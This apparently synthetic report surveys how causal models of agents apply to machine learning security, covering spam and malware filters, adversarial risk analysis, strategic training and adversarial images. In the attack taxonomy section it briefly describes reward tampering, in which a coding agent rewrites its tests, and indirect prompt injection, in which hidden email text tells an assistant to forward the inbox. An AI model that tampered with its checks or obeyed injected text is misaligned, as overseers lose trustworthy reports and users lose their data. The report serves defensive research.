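# Causal models of agents in the security analysis of machine learning systems

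## Machine learning security and causal models of agents

Machine learning security studies how people can deliberately make systems that learn from data fail, and how to build systems that withstand such attempts. A causal model of an agent is a graph, usually accompanied by equations, that shows what a decision-maker can observe, what it can change and what it wants. The two subjects developed largely separately, but they are connected because attackers are agents. A spammer or fraudster chooses an action for its expected results, and would choose differently if the defence were different. A model that leaves this out treats the attacker as a natural process that does not respond to the defence.

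### Attack and accident

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "robustness" to mean a learning system's ability to withstand attacks on its security and privacy. The taxonomy does not cover failures that arise without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. Elsewhere in machine learning, "robustness" covers a system's ability to handle ordinary changes in conditions, such as fog in front of a camera or the adoption of a diagnostic model by a hospital in another city.

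Robustness to accident and robustness to attack differ in who or what chooses the change to the input. To measure robustness to accident, an evaluator samples changes at the rates at which they occur in the world and counts the errors. To measure robustness to attack, the evaluator lets an opponent choose the change that suits them best for each input, then counts the errors again. A model that fails on one change in a million does very well on average, but may be worthless against someone who can find that change and use it every time.

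Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, draw the same distinction for AI as a whole. They define safety as the avoidance of unintended harm, and security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. They illustrate this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can append a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver can recompute it to detect corruption. A checksum, however carefully designed, does not stop an attacker who rewrites the message, because she can compute a new one for the new text. A message authentication code does stop her, because computing it requires a secret key that she lacks.

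Not everyone separates safety from security by intent. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use under safety. The division is still worth keeping because an analyst can use it to tell whether the source of the trouble will react to the defence.

### Five kinds of attack

Evasion means altering an input at the time of use so that a trained model errs. Spam is the standard example. Spammers misspell words that would identify a message as spam or replace them with synonyms, and they add "good words", which are frequent in legitimate mail and rare in spam, as *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) describes.

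Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker alters the training data so that the model learns to behave as he wants. For example, a spammer might slip his own messages into the mail labeled legitimate that a filter learns from. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, and the first against spam filters to 2008.

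An attacker can steal a model or its training data without changing the model's behaviour. The attacker sends queries to the deployed model and infers its parameters or training data from the answers. One variant, membership inference, determines whether a particular record was in the training set. If the model was trained on the patients of a single clinic, this reveals who was a patient there.

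Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a language model agent reads while doing a task for its user. For example, an assistant summarising the morning's email might open a message that contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The attacker does not need access to the user's account because the assistant already has it.

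Reward tampering differs from the other four in that it need not involve an outsider. A system tampers with its reward when it gains reward by changing the process that computes it instead of doing the intended task, as when a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests rewrites the tests. The concept comes from safety research, and the NIST taxonomy has no entry for it. Lin and colleagues' definitions make it a safety problem, a case of misaligned objectives. It can also be read as a security problem and grouped with the other four, because a training process that optimises hard for reward will find weak points in the reward computation, much as an intruder finds them in a network, and safeguards built for accidents will not withstand that optimisation.

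### Equations and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each computing the variable from its direct causes and random noise. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in writing the model as a tuple ⟨*E*, *V*, *F*, *P*⟩. *E* is the set of noise variables, *V* is the set of variables of interest, *F* contains one function for each member of *V*, and *P* is a probability distribution over the noise. The noise terms are independent of one another, and no variable may cause itself, either directly or through other variables. Sampling the noise and then evaluating the equations in order, causes before effects, gives every variable a value. The model's graph has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects.

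An intervention replaces a variable's equation and leaves the other equations unchanged. A hard intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), sets the variable *X* to a constant *x*, while a soft intervention substitutes some other function.

Two variables are enough to show why this matters for security. Let *Y* be whether an email is spam and *W* whether it contains the word "meeting". The arrow runs from *Y* to *W*, since people with real meetings write about them. Suppose that half of all mail is spam, and that the word occurs in 40% of genuine messages and 2% of spam. Anyone who sees the word in a message can then be about 95% confident that the message is genuine (0.20 divided by 0.21). Now intervene, and put the word into every message. The equation for *Y* is as it was, so among messages containing "meeting" the genuine share is 50%. A filter trained on ordinary mail has learned the 95%, and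 the spammer who pastes the word in lives off the difference. (Hence the interest in an *invariant set*, a set of features whose statistical relation to the outcome stays the same under every allowed intervention.)

We can also use the same equations to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether the filter would have delivered this blocked message if it had contained the word. To do so, we use what actually happened to update the probabilities of the noise, change the equation for *W*, and run the model again.

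### One spammer, one filter

The model so far contains no decisions. An influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Chance nodes have equations, as before. Utility nodes record what an agent is trying to maximise. Decision nodes have no equation until the agent supplies one, called its policy, which is the rule it uses to turn what it observes into a decision. With several agents, the diagram is a causal game. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) defines causal games so that every possible choice of policies turns the game into an ordinary causal model, in which interventions have their usual meaning.

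In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) draw a diagram of this sort for a classifier and its adversary and test it on spam. In the table below, "the filter" means the software and whoever tunes it.

| Variable | Kind of node | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| *Y*: spam or genuine | chance | noise |
| *X*: the words as first written | chance | *Y* and noise |
| *A*: the alteration | decision, spammer | the spammer's policy, given *Y* and *X* |
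| *X′*: the words as received | chance | *X* and *A* |
| *V*: block or deliver | decision, filter | the filter's policy, given *X′* |
| *U*(spammer) | utility | *V*, *Y* and the cost of *A* |
| *U*(filter) | utility | *V* and *Y* |

The arrows into a decision node show what the agent observes, and a missing arrow means that the agent does not observe that variable. The spammer sees his own message and knows that it is spam. The filter receives only the altered words, without the original message or a record of the changes, and has to predict whether the message is spam.

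A filter is vulnerable to altered spam if its designers don't account for *A*. Naveiro and colleagues trained a standard filter on unaltered mail from a collection of 4,601 emails, then let a simulated spammer add at most one good word to each spam message in the test set. The filter missed a large share of the altered spam.

### Whether the spammer knows

The table shows that the spammer observes *Y* and *X*, but not whether he knows the filter's policy. Hammond and colleagues add this information with a second layer of nodes. Each variable gets a *mechanism* node, which holds the rule or probabilities that govern it. Arrows between mechanism nodes show which rules an agent takes into account when it picks its own. If the spammer tunes his messages to the filter, an arrow runs from the filter's rule to the spammer's rule.

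That layer allows two kinds of change to a game. In a *pre-policy* intervention, the agents know of the change before they choose their policies and may choose differently because of it. In a *post-policy* intervention, the change comes after they have chosen, and they keep their policies even if those no longer make sense. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a job market in which a firm hires on the basis of a university degree. The spam example that follows is this report's own application of their definitions to security.

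Suppose the filter blocks every message containing a sales pitch unless it also contains "meeting" or "invoice". The spammer gains 5 for a delivered message and loses 5 for a blocked one. Including "meeting" reduces his payoff by 0.5, and including "invoice" reduces it by 1. He therefore nets 4.5 with "meeting", 4 with "invoice" and −5 with neither, so he uses "meeting". The operator then edits the filter so that "meeting" no longer exempts a message from blocking.

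If the edit is post-policy, the spammer keeps adding "meeting", so the filter blocks everything he sends and he loses 5.5 on each message. If it is pre-policy, he compares his options again and switches to "invoice", which still nets him 4, and the filter blocks nothing he sends. The same edit stops all of the spam or none of it, depending only on whether the spammer chose his policy after learning of the edit.

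This example shows most of what goes wrong in testing defences. An engineer who replays last month's spam against this month's filter measures a post-policy effect, but the filter's operator will experience the pre-policy effect. In security terms, the spammer who switches words is an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it. Vassilev and colleagues class adaptive attacks as white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. They concede that this is a very strong assumption, but justify it as a way to test a defence against the worst case.

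An attacker can also learn about a defence without being told. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which builds a formal test of agency on this kind of adaptation, considers a mouse placed repeatedly in the same small maze. The mouse can learn about and adjust to a change that lasts through every trial, but a change in a single trial catches it unprepared. Similarly, a filter rule that is in force for one afternoon may well surprise a spammer, but if it stays in place for a year, he will have worked it out from his undelivered mail. Hammond and colleagues stress that "pre" and "post" refer to the information available to the agent, not to dates.

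In security, one side must usually know of changes that the other does not. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to cover such changes. It shows that any set of interventions, each visible to an arbitrary subset of the agents, breaks down into an ordered series of simple steps, with each agent choosing its policy at the point in the series that matches what it knows. A change that rewards cooperation can lead to a worse outcome if only one agent knows about it. In one example, two prisoners each do best by betraying the other, and serve four years between them. The rules then change so that both would go free if both cooperated, but only one prisoner is told. She now has a reason to cooperate, but her partner still has none. If she chooses between her two options with equal probability, the expected total rises to four and a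 half years.

### Best response, equilibrium and commitment

The spammer who switched to "invoice" was playing a *best response*, a policy that maximizes an agent's expected utility when the other agents' policies are held fixed. This is simple while the filter stays fixed, but if the filter also responds, the two can keep cycling through the same policies.

In a simplified version of the example, "meeting" is the only good word. Of every three messages containing a sales pitch, two are spam and one is a genuine message that mentions a meeting. The filter scores 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. If the filter treats the word as a sign that a message is genuine, the spammer should add it. But then the filter should ignore the word, so the spammer should stop taking the trouble to add it, and the filter can safely rely on it again.

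A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. This game has only one, and in it both agents randomize. The filter trusts the word one time in twenty, so the spammer's expected payoff is −5 whether or not he adds it. The spammer adds the word to half his messages, so the filter's expected payoff is 1/3 whether or not it trusts the word. Other games have several equilibria, so a causal question about them may have several answers. In the job market of Hammond and colleagues, sending every worker to university without the firm's knowledge gives the average worker a payoff anywhere from −1.5 to 3.5, depending on which equilibrium the workers and the firm were in beforehand.

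In a *Stackelberg game*, one agent, the leader, commits to a policy first, and the follower sees it and responds. Committing first can benefit the leader. If the filter announces that it will trust "meeting" slightly less than one time in twenty, adding the word leaves the spammer worse off, so the spammer stops. The filter's expected score then rises from 0.333 to just under 0.367, because it can let a few genuine messages through at no risk. The gain is small and depends on the spammer reading the policy correctly. Mishra and colleagues represent such a commitment as an intervention on the mechanism node that holds the leader's policy, and the follower knows of this intervention before choosing. In their example, commitment raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3.

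In machine learning the leader is normally the learner. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which a data provider manipulates the data after observing the model, and lists spam filtering and malware detection among its uses. This order of play seems right for a filter that anybody can probe by sending it mail. According to the Bayesian overview *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), the original version also assumes that the attacker knows the defender's model in full and that the defender knows the attacker's costs and options perfectly. A spammer may come close to knowing the filter that well, but it is hard to see how the filter's operator could know the spammer's costs and options perfectly. Naveiro and colleagues reject the assumption of such complete knowledge as unrealistic in security.

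### Who is the agent?

Both sides in the spam game are agents, but most work on the subject focuses on one decision-maker. This work falls into four groups, according to which decision-maker it focuses on.

The most obvious agent to model is the attacker, whose goals and knowledge the defender has to estimate. Another is the person whom the system classifies, such as a loan applicant who rearranges his finances because he has heard what the bank's model rewards. His choices change the data the model receives even if he is honest and means no harm. One can also treat the learning system itself as the agent and ask which parts of its surroundings it has reason to control. An agent has what Everitt and colleagues call an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable when it can raise its utility by influencing that variable. If the variable is the reward computation, the agent has an incentive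 to tamper with it. The last case is a language model that uses tools. It acts for its user but reads text from anyone, so the analyst has to find out whose words caused a given action.

Researchers developed causal models of agents mainly to analyse safety. *Discovering Agents* states this purpose at the start, and *Agent Incentives* presents its results as helping to judge whether a system is safe and fair. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues list their guiding questions in the introduction to a series of posts for the Causal Incentives Working Group, a research collective: how to make advanced AI do what people want, what counts as sufficient evidence of safety, and how to preserve human control. None of these questions is about intruders, and the closest remark in the introduction is that misaligned agents, unlike asteroids, "might be distinctly adversarial and active threats".

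Research on the security uses is spread across several fields. Statisticians and decision analysts model attackers whose aims are uncertain, machine learning researchers study prediction games and shifting data, and work on prompt injection comes mostly from computer security. These groups do not always share a vocabulary, and each group's choice of which agent to model limits the attacks it can describe. For example, a graph whose only decision node belongs to a spammer cannot represent reward tampering, while a graph of only a learning system and its reward leaves out any attacker who could plant an instruction in an email.

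## Modelling the attacker as an agent with uncertain goals

People wrote the spam in a filter's training data to get past an earlier filter. Once a new filter is in place, the senders adapt to it, and the word frequencies it learned go out of date. A statistician can measure this drift afterwards, but to predict it she needs to know what the senders want, what they lose by rewording their messages and what they believe about the filter. This is the reason for giving the attacker a decision node. With the attacker's aims in the graph, the defender can work out how the attacker would respond to a filter that nobody has installed yet. She also need not defend against alterations that would gain him nothing, such as making somebody else's invoice look like spam.

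The attacker's goals also affect whether to defend at all. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that many threats do not justify a robust model, because an attack is unlikely or because a safeguard outside the model works better. Judging how likely an attack is requires some idea of who would carry it out and why.

### Two decision-makers in one diagram

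David Rios Insua and colleagues, in the Bayesian overview *Adversarial Machine Learning*, turn this idea into a procedure called adversarial risk analysis. Unlike most theory about causal models of agents, it was designed for security. It begins with a *two-agent influence diagram*, the kind of graph already drawn for the spammer and the filter. The procedure is used to advise only the defender. She treats the attacker's choice as another uncertainty, so she replaces his decision node with a chance node, to which she must assign probabilities.

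Let *d* be her defence, *a* his attack and *o* the outcome, and let the subscript 1 mark the defender and 2 the attacker. Each has a utility function *u* and a set of beliefs *p* about how the outcome depends on the two choices. Their expected utilities are

*ψ*₁(*d*, *a*) = Σₒ *u*₁(*d*, *o*) *p*₁(*o* | *d*, *a*)

*ψ*₂(*d*, *a*) = Σₒ *u*₂(*a*, *o*) *p*₂(*o* | *d*, *a*)

with integrals in place of sums if the outcomes are continuous. If the defender knew *u*₂ and *p*₂, she could compute his best attack *b*(*d*) against each defence and pick the *d* that maximises *ψ*₁(*d*, *b*(*d*)). That is the Stackelberg solution. Since she doesn't know them, she describes her uncertainty with a probability distribution *F* over possible pairs (*u*₂, *p*₂). Each draw from *F* is a possible attacker, who has a best attack of his own. The probability she gives to an attack is the share of possible attackers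 who would choose it:

*π*(*a* | *d*) = Pr(*a* maximises *ψ*₂(*d*, *a*), when *u*₂ and *p*₂ come from *F*)

She then chooses the *d* that maximises Σₐ *ψ*₁(*d*, *a*) *π*(*a* | *d*). In practice, a computer estimates *π*(*a* | *d*) by drawing a large number of attackers, solving each one's problem and counting how often each *a* is chosen.

Because *π* depends on *d*, changing the defence changes the attacks the defender expects. This is a pre-policy intervention in Hammond and colleagues' terms, though Rios Insua and colleagues do not use the phrase.

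These formulas suit an attacker who sees the defence before he acts. The overview has a template for each of three states of knowledge:

| What the attacker knows | Arrows in the diagram | What the defender must estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The whole system (white box) | from her decision to his | his utilities and his beliefs about outcomes |
| Nothing of her choice (black box) | none between the decisions | the same, and his guess about her choice |
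| Her choice, but not some private fact *v* (grey box) | from her decision to his, and from *v* to her decision only | the same, and what he infers about *v* from her choice |

A grey-box attacker might know which data the defender used for training but have no access to the trained model. Rios Insua and colleagues consider this the most common situation in security, and think almost nobody, except perhaps insiders, has white-box knowledge.

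Without an arrow between the decisions, the defender faces a regress. To predict the attack, she must estimate what the attacker expects her to do, which depends on how he models her problem, including her model of him. The recommendation is to keep adding levels of reasoning while she has information to put in them, then use a distribution that favours no option at the next level. This stopping point seems sensible, but it is a convention, and an attacker who reasons one level further than she did will surprise her.

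Once the defender has the templates, she works in three steps. She first models the attacker. His goals determine his utility node, his knowledge determines the arrows into his decision, and his capabilities determine which parts of her diagram he can affect. She then simulates attacks by drawing from *F*. Finally, she joins the two diagrams and chooses the defence that does best on average over the simulated attacks.

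### Why not assume that each side knows the other's payoffs?

Game theory usually assumes *common knowledge*, meaning that each side knows the other's utilities and beliefs, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues object that attackers try to hide this information. They add that Dalvi and colleagues, whose 2004 paper began the study of classification as a game against an adversary, also doubted the assumption.

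In the games of incomplete information that John Harsanyi introduced, each player has a private *type*, which fixes that player's utilities and beliefs, and the others know only how probable each type is. But all players must start from the same probabilities over types, and a bank and the people defrauding it have no obvious reason to agree on those. Adversarial risk analysis needs no such agreement because it uses only the defender's probabilities. As a result, its answer need not be an equilibrium, and the method does not correct the defender's probabilities if they are poor.

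A further complaint is that solutions built on exact payoffs can be unstable. A small example shows how.

### A spammer with an unknown gain

Suppose that rewording a message costs a spammer 1 and, by his own estimate, raises its chance of getting through by 0.5. If it gets through, he gains *g*. Rewording is then worth 0.5*g* − 1 to him, so he rewords if *g* exceeds 2. The defender thinks *g* is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 5, and therefore puts the chance of rewording at 0.6.

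Let 40% of mail be spam, and call a message clean if it contains none of the usual spam wording. Clean wording appears in 90% of genuine mail, 10% of untouched spam and all reworded spam. A defender who ignores attacks calculates the chance that a clean message is spam as

(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.58 ≈ 6.9%

A defender who models them first works out how much spam arrives clean, which is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. Her answer is

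(0.4 × 0.64) / (0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.256 / 0.796 ≈ 32.2%

Both figures are below one half, so if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, both defenders deliver the message. But suppose that missing a spam message is five times as bad as blocking a genuine one, as it might be if the spam carries malware. Blocking is then the better choice when the probability of spam is above one sixth, so only the second defender blocks the message.

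Suppose instead that a defender believes she knows *g* exactly. If she sets it at 2.1, she expects every spammer to reword, and her figure is 42.6%. If she sets it at 1.9, she expects none to reword, and her figure is 6.9%. Her figure changes sixfold over a difference in *g* that she cannot measure. The defender with a range of possible gains sees no such jump. If she raises the upper end of her range from 5 to 6, her figure only moves from 32.2% to 34.1%.

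The 0.5 is a bigger problem than *g* because it is the spammer's belief about the filter, and the filter is about to change. If the defender starts blocking clean messages, rewording no longer helps and spammers should stop doing it. One pass through the calculation finds the defender's best response to spammers who still expect the old filter. To go further, the defender has to follow the regress described above.

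### Experiments on spam and malware

Naveiro and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole messages. If a filter receives the message *x′*, its probability given that the message is spam is

Pr(*x′* | spam) = Σₓ Pr(*x* | spam) Pr(spammer turns *x* into *x′*)

where the sum covers every original *x* that could have become *x′*. In the example above there were two kinds of original, clean spam and spam in the usual wording, and the formula gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 again. The filter weighs the result against Pr(*x′* | genuine), which needs no correction if spammers leave other people's mail alone.

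Their method, ACRA, builds on a naive Bayes filter, a standard type that treats the words in a message as independent of one another. For the test with one added good word, they recorded which of 54 words occurred in each email, trained on three quarters of the collection, tested on the rest and repeated this 100 times. The simulated spammer gained 5 if an email was delivered, lost 5 if it was blocked and lost 0.5 for adding the word.

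| Filter | Test mail | Accuracy | Spam missed | Genuine mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | unaltered | 88.6% | 19% | about 7% |
| Naive Bayes | attacked | 76.1% | 50% | about 7% |
| ACRA | attacked | 91.9% | 17.7% | 1.9% |

(The published figure for genuine mail blocked by naive Bayes is 68%, which is impossible at 88.6% accuracy. A misplaced decimal point would explain it.)

Oddly, ACRA did better on attacked mail than naive Bayes did on unaltered mail. Naveiro and colleagues attribute most of this difference to genuine messages that look like spam. Adding a word is so easy that the spammer nearly always does it, so a message that looks like unaltered spam probably isn't spam, and ACRA lets it through. This reasoning depends on the spammer behaving as predicted. A spammer who alters nothing would presumably benefit from the same leniency, and the test mail contained hardly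 any unaltered spam.

The defender in this experiment also had very good information. Her distributions for the spammer's payoffs were centred on the true values, and her estimate of his gain had a standard deviation of only 0.1 around 5. To see what happens when she is wrong, Naveiro and colleagues made the spammer's beliefs about his chance of being caught differ from those she assumed. They then compared ACRA with the game-theoretic solution, which treats those beliefs as known. When the spammer behaved almost as assumed, the two did about equally well, and ACRA did worse if it allowed for more uncertainty than there was. As he departed further from the assumption, the game-theoretic filter performed worse, while ACRA's accuracy stayed above 87% in every setting. This supports the argument against assuming common knowledge. However, the experiment varied only the spammer's beliefs, so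 it did not test what happens when he has goals that the defender failed to imagine.

In a harder test on three collections of email, the spammer could add two words. ACRA's accuracy was 90.4%, 82.4% and 95.8%, compared with 72.4%, 53.4% and 80.0% for naive Bayes. Naive Bayes missed every spam message in two of the collections. In one of those two, which held mail from the energy company Enron, ACRA still missed 30.5% of the spam.

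This approach can take a lot of computation. If a spammer may change any of 54 words, each message has 2⁵⁴ possible originals, about 18 quadrillion. Limiting him to one or two added words makes the sum manageable, and the filter can also sample the originals instead of checking them all. In the one-word test, sampling half of them reduced accuracy only from 91.9% to 90.5%, while sampling a tenth reduced it to 84.1%.

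In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) extended the method to more than two classes and other types of classifier. Their main test used programs described by 76 yes-or-no features. Half the programs were harmless, and the rest were trojans, adware or viruses. An ordinary regression classifier classified 69% of the programs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 53% when a simulated attacker could change one feature of each malicious program, and to 42% when the attacker could change four.

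Their defence works backwards from the program it receives. It draws possible originals, simulates what an attacker would do to each, and keeps those for which the result is close enough to the program that arrived. It then classifies the originals it has kept. In a test against one-feature attacks, this reached 66% accuracy, compared with 52% for the undefended classifier. A third classifier, which also allowed for a one-feature change but treated every possible original as equally likely, got 52% too. In this test, therefore, knowing that the program had been tampered with did not improve accuracy without a model of the attacker's goals. This is the best experimental evidence for including the attacker in the graph, although the defender's beliefs were again centred on the truth.

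The method is too slow for images, so Gallego and colleagues moved the simulation into training. They trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits while a simulated attacker altered them, and they added randomness to the strength of the attack, the number of steps in it and the network's own parameters. This made the network substantially more robust to two standard attacks. But the simulated attacker always has the same goal, to make the correct answer less probable, so the defender is uncertain about his technique rather than his goals.

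Gallego's doctoral thesis, *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, reports that logistic regression and neural network spam filters also recovered accuracy under attack after similar training. The defence's own designers wrote the simulated attackers in all of these experiments. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) presents optimal attacks on Bayesian models in general. The attacks were not tested on ACRA, but they are a reason not to assume that a model is safe because it tracks its own uncertainty.

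If the two sides meet repeatedly, the defender can learn about her opponent. Rios Insua and colleagues illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which each player does best by holding firm while the other gives way, and both do very badly if neither gives way. When both players used ordinary reinforcement learning, which ignores the opponent, they settled into a poor outcome. A defender who counted how often her opponent had made each move, and responded to those frequencies, reached the outcome she liked best. An opponent who noticed the counting could make misleading moves for a while.

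### Defending against a set of possible goals

The digit-reading network faced an attacker who wanted any error at all. That is the usual assumption in *adversarial training*, which trains a model on altered examples. For each example, training looks for the alteration *δ*, within some size limit *ε*, that does the most damage, and then adjusts the model to reduce the damage:

minimise over models *h*: the average of max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of loss(*h*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)

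Ordinary adversarial training assumes an opponent who gains from every error the classifier makes. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, call this "a rather harsh perspective" and think it makes models unnecessarily conservative. Their alternative, *strategic training*, assumes an opponent who has his own goals and harms the classifier only where that serves them. If the defender knew his utility for each possible prediction, she could work out how he would alter each input and train on the result. Since she usually doesn't, she specifies a set of utilities he might have and trains the model to withstand all of them. The largest possible set includes an opponent who gains from every error, which makes strategic training the same as ordinary adversarial training. With a smaller set, the model has fewer attacks to withstand and can be more accurate.

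In experiments on image classification, Ehrenberg and colleagues found that even a little knowledge of the opponent's incentives can help, though how much depended on how those incentives relate to the structure of the task.

A hypothetical cheque reader shows why the structure matters. The software gives each handwritten digit a score and reads it as a 7 if the score is above some cutoff, and otherwise as a 1. Genuine 1s score evenly between 0 and 4, genuine 7s score evenly between 6 and 10, and a careful pen stroke can shift a score by up to 2. If people may alter digits in either direction, any cutoff from 4 to 6 misreads a quarter of all digits in the worst case. With a cutoff of 5, that means a quarter of the 1s and a quarter of the 7s. If the bank knows that only payees tamper with cheques, and that they want larger sums, it can rule out anyone turning a 7 into a 1 and set the cutoff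 at 6. Altered 1s score at most 6 and genuine 7s score at least 6, so the reader makes no errors.

However, the bank may be wrong about who is tampering. Suppose that some account holders shape their 7s to look like 1s, so that the bank takes less from their accounts. With the cutoff at 6, they succeed with half of their 7s, twice as many as with the cutoff at 5. The same cutoff that helps the bank if it guesses the attacker's goals correctly makes it more vulnerable if it guesses wrong. An attacker who learns which goals the defence left out also knows which attacks are more likely to succeed.

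Ehrenberg and colleagues can reply that a defender who is unsure can enlarge her set of possible goals, and that at the limit this gives her adversarial training, so she is no worse off than if she had used that. This is true, but enlarging the set gives up the accuracy that was the reason for using the method. The problem is also most serious when she is confident in a set that is wrong, because she then sees no reason to enlarge it. They also consider inferring an opponent's goals from his past attacks. Those attacks are better evidence than intuition, but they come from people who found the old defence worth attacking. The account holders, for example, may not have bothered until the bank moved its cutoff.

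Assigning probabilities to the attacker's goals, as adversarial risk analysis does, may not solve the problem either. Suppose the bank gives a 90% chance to tampering by payees and 10% to tampering by account holders, and minimises its expected errors. It still chooses a cutoff of 6, because each step towards 5 adds nine times as many expected errors in the likely case as it removes in the unlikely one. That choice is reasonable if the 10% stays at 10%, but bad if account holders hear about the cutoff. The bank therefore needs the probability of each attack to depend on its defence, as *π*(*a* | *d*) does, and needs to get that dependence right. Strategic training protects fully against every goal in the set, however improbable, so it seems the better choice when the defender can list the possible goals but has no sound basis for assigning them probabilities.

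### Which attacks this covers

All the experiments concern evasion, and those on spam and malware cover only attacks that make something bad pass as good. Handling attacks that get genuine mail blocked would require a second sum, over the genuine messages that could have been the original. Naveiro and colleagues write out this formula but do not test it, and they leave cases with several attackers to later work.

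The overview's general diagram represents poisoning as a second attacker decision, which alters the training data before the model learns from them. The defender then has to average over possible original training sets as well as over the inputs. The spam and malware experiments avoid this by assuming that the training data are clean. This assumption is a problem even for evasion, because a real spam archive already contains reworded messages, and treating them as unaltered makes the filter's estimate of future rewording inaccurate.

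Rios Insua and colleagues list stealing information about a model among an attacker's possible goals. Their templates could represent a thief who chooses his queries, but their worked examples don't include one. Indirect prompt injection would also fit in principle, with whoever wrote the hidden instruction as the attacker. But the attacker wouldn't be limited to adding words from a short list, so neither the set of possible attacks nor the set of possible original inputs has an obvious boundary. The method also assumes that the defender has included the right people in the graph, and that the attacker changes how an input looks without changing what it is. Other games drop this last assumption and let the follower intervene on features that may affect the true outcome. The method doesn't cover reward tampering, because the learning system is on the defender's side of these diagrams.

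## Choosing features whose link to the outcome survives manipulation

A defender may know which features an attacker can change without knowing the attacker's goals. For example, a spammer can write any words he likes, but he has much less control over how many people marked his earlier messages as junk. If a filter relies on those complaints and ignores the wording, he gains little by rewording his messages, whatever his goals are. To choose features this way, the defender needs a causal graph showing which features the attacker can alter and how each feature relates to the outcome she is predicting.

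### Adversarial images as interventions

Between 2020 and 2023, several groups applied causal graphs to adversarial images, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a neural network misclassify them. The groups draw different graphs but broadly agree that the network has learned to use patterns, such as faint textures, that accompany an object without making it what it is, and that the attacker changes those patterns.

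Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, divide the causes of an image into the label, causes that nobody can manipulate in practice (such as a person's handwriting), and causes that an attacker can manipulate (such as rotation). They define a valid attack as an intervention on the manipulable causes alone. Their network models these causes separately and adjusts to new manipulations as it encounters them. On handwritten digits, it withstood two standard attacks much better than an ordinary network, and the adjustment added a further 20 to 40 percentage points of accuracy. However, both attacks compute the alteration from the correct label and the network under attack, and their causal graph has no arrow from the network to the alteration. Zhang, Zhang and Li acknowledge that their model excludes such attacks.

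*CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) includes that arrow. In its graph, an image's "content" determines its label, while content and an independent "style" together produce the image. The perturbation depends on the image, the label and the network's parameters. Style has no effect on the label, but once the image is known, style carries information about content and therefore about the label. A network that learns this association will fail when an attacker changes it. The defence adds a term to adversarial training that keeps the association the same on altered images as on natural ones.

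Two other papers use an *instrument*, a variable that affects the image but is unrelated to the hidden patterns that mislead the network. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (Tang, Tao and Zhang, 2021) assumes that such patterns influence both the image and the label. Its instrument is a mask that samples the image densely around one point and sparsely elsewhere, as the retina does. *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) uses features inside a network, and its instrument is the difference between an altered image's features and the original's. It estimates the causal features through a zero-sum game between two models, where one is trained to extract features that predict the label and the other to produce the worst cases for the first.

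None of these graphs has a decision node for the attacker, who appears only as an intervention. In CausalAdv, the perturbation's equation selects the alteration that maximises the network's error. This is a limited form of choice, because the attacker has no other goal and the model leaves out the resources an attack requires. A defender cannot use such a graph to work out whether an attack would be worthwhile for the attacker.

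The designers of these defences tested them themselves, and CausalAdv's gains are modest. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, two established forms of adversarial training scored 49.58% and 52.46% against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Adding the causal term raised the scores to 51.56% and 54.09%. CausalAdv's designers also adapted an attack to their own defence, but it lowered accuracy on a smaller network only from 51.82% to 51.68%. Running the ordinary attack for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered it to 48.05%, so the adapted attack was not a demanding test. Tang and colleagues report that their method also withstands AutoAttack, but they note that many earlier defences with strong claims had not been fairly tested, for example against an adaptive attacker. We would learn more from an attack that an outsider designed to defeat a particular defence than from any of these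 figures.

These methods also depend on unobserved quantities, such as "style". The network has to estimate them, and an attacker can target the estimates. The causal approach is easier to apply and check when the features are named variables, such as income or account age.

### Gaming and improvement

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, consider a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants learn of this and contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the applicants have improved. If good engineers merely tend to contribute more, the applicants have changed the prediction without changing their skill, which is *gaming*.

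In the formal version, a person with features *x* chooses the action *a* that maximises *f*(*x* + *a*) − *c*(*a*; *x*), the classifier's verdict minus the cost of the change. The improvement that a classifier *f* brings about is

*I*(*f*) = average of *Y* after people respond to *f* − average of *Y* before

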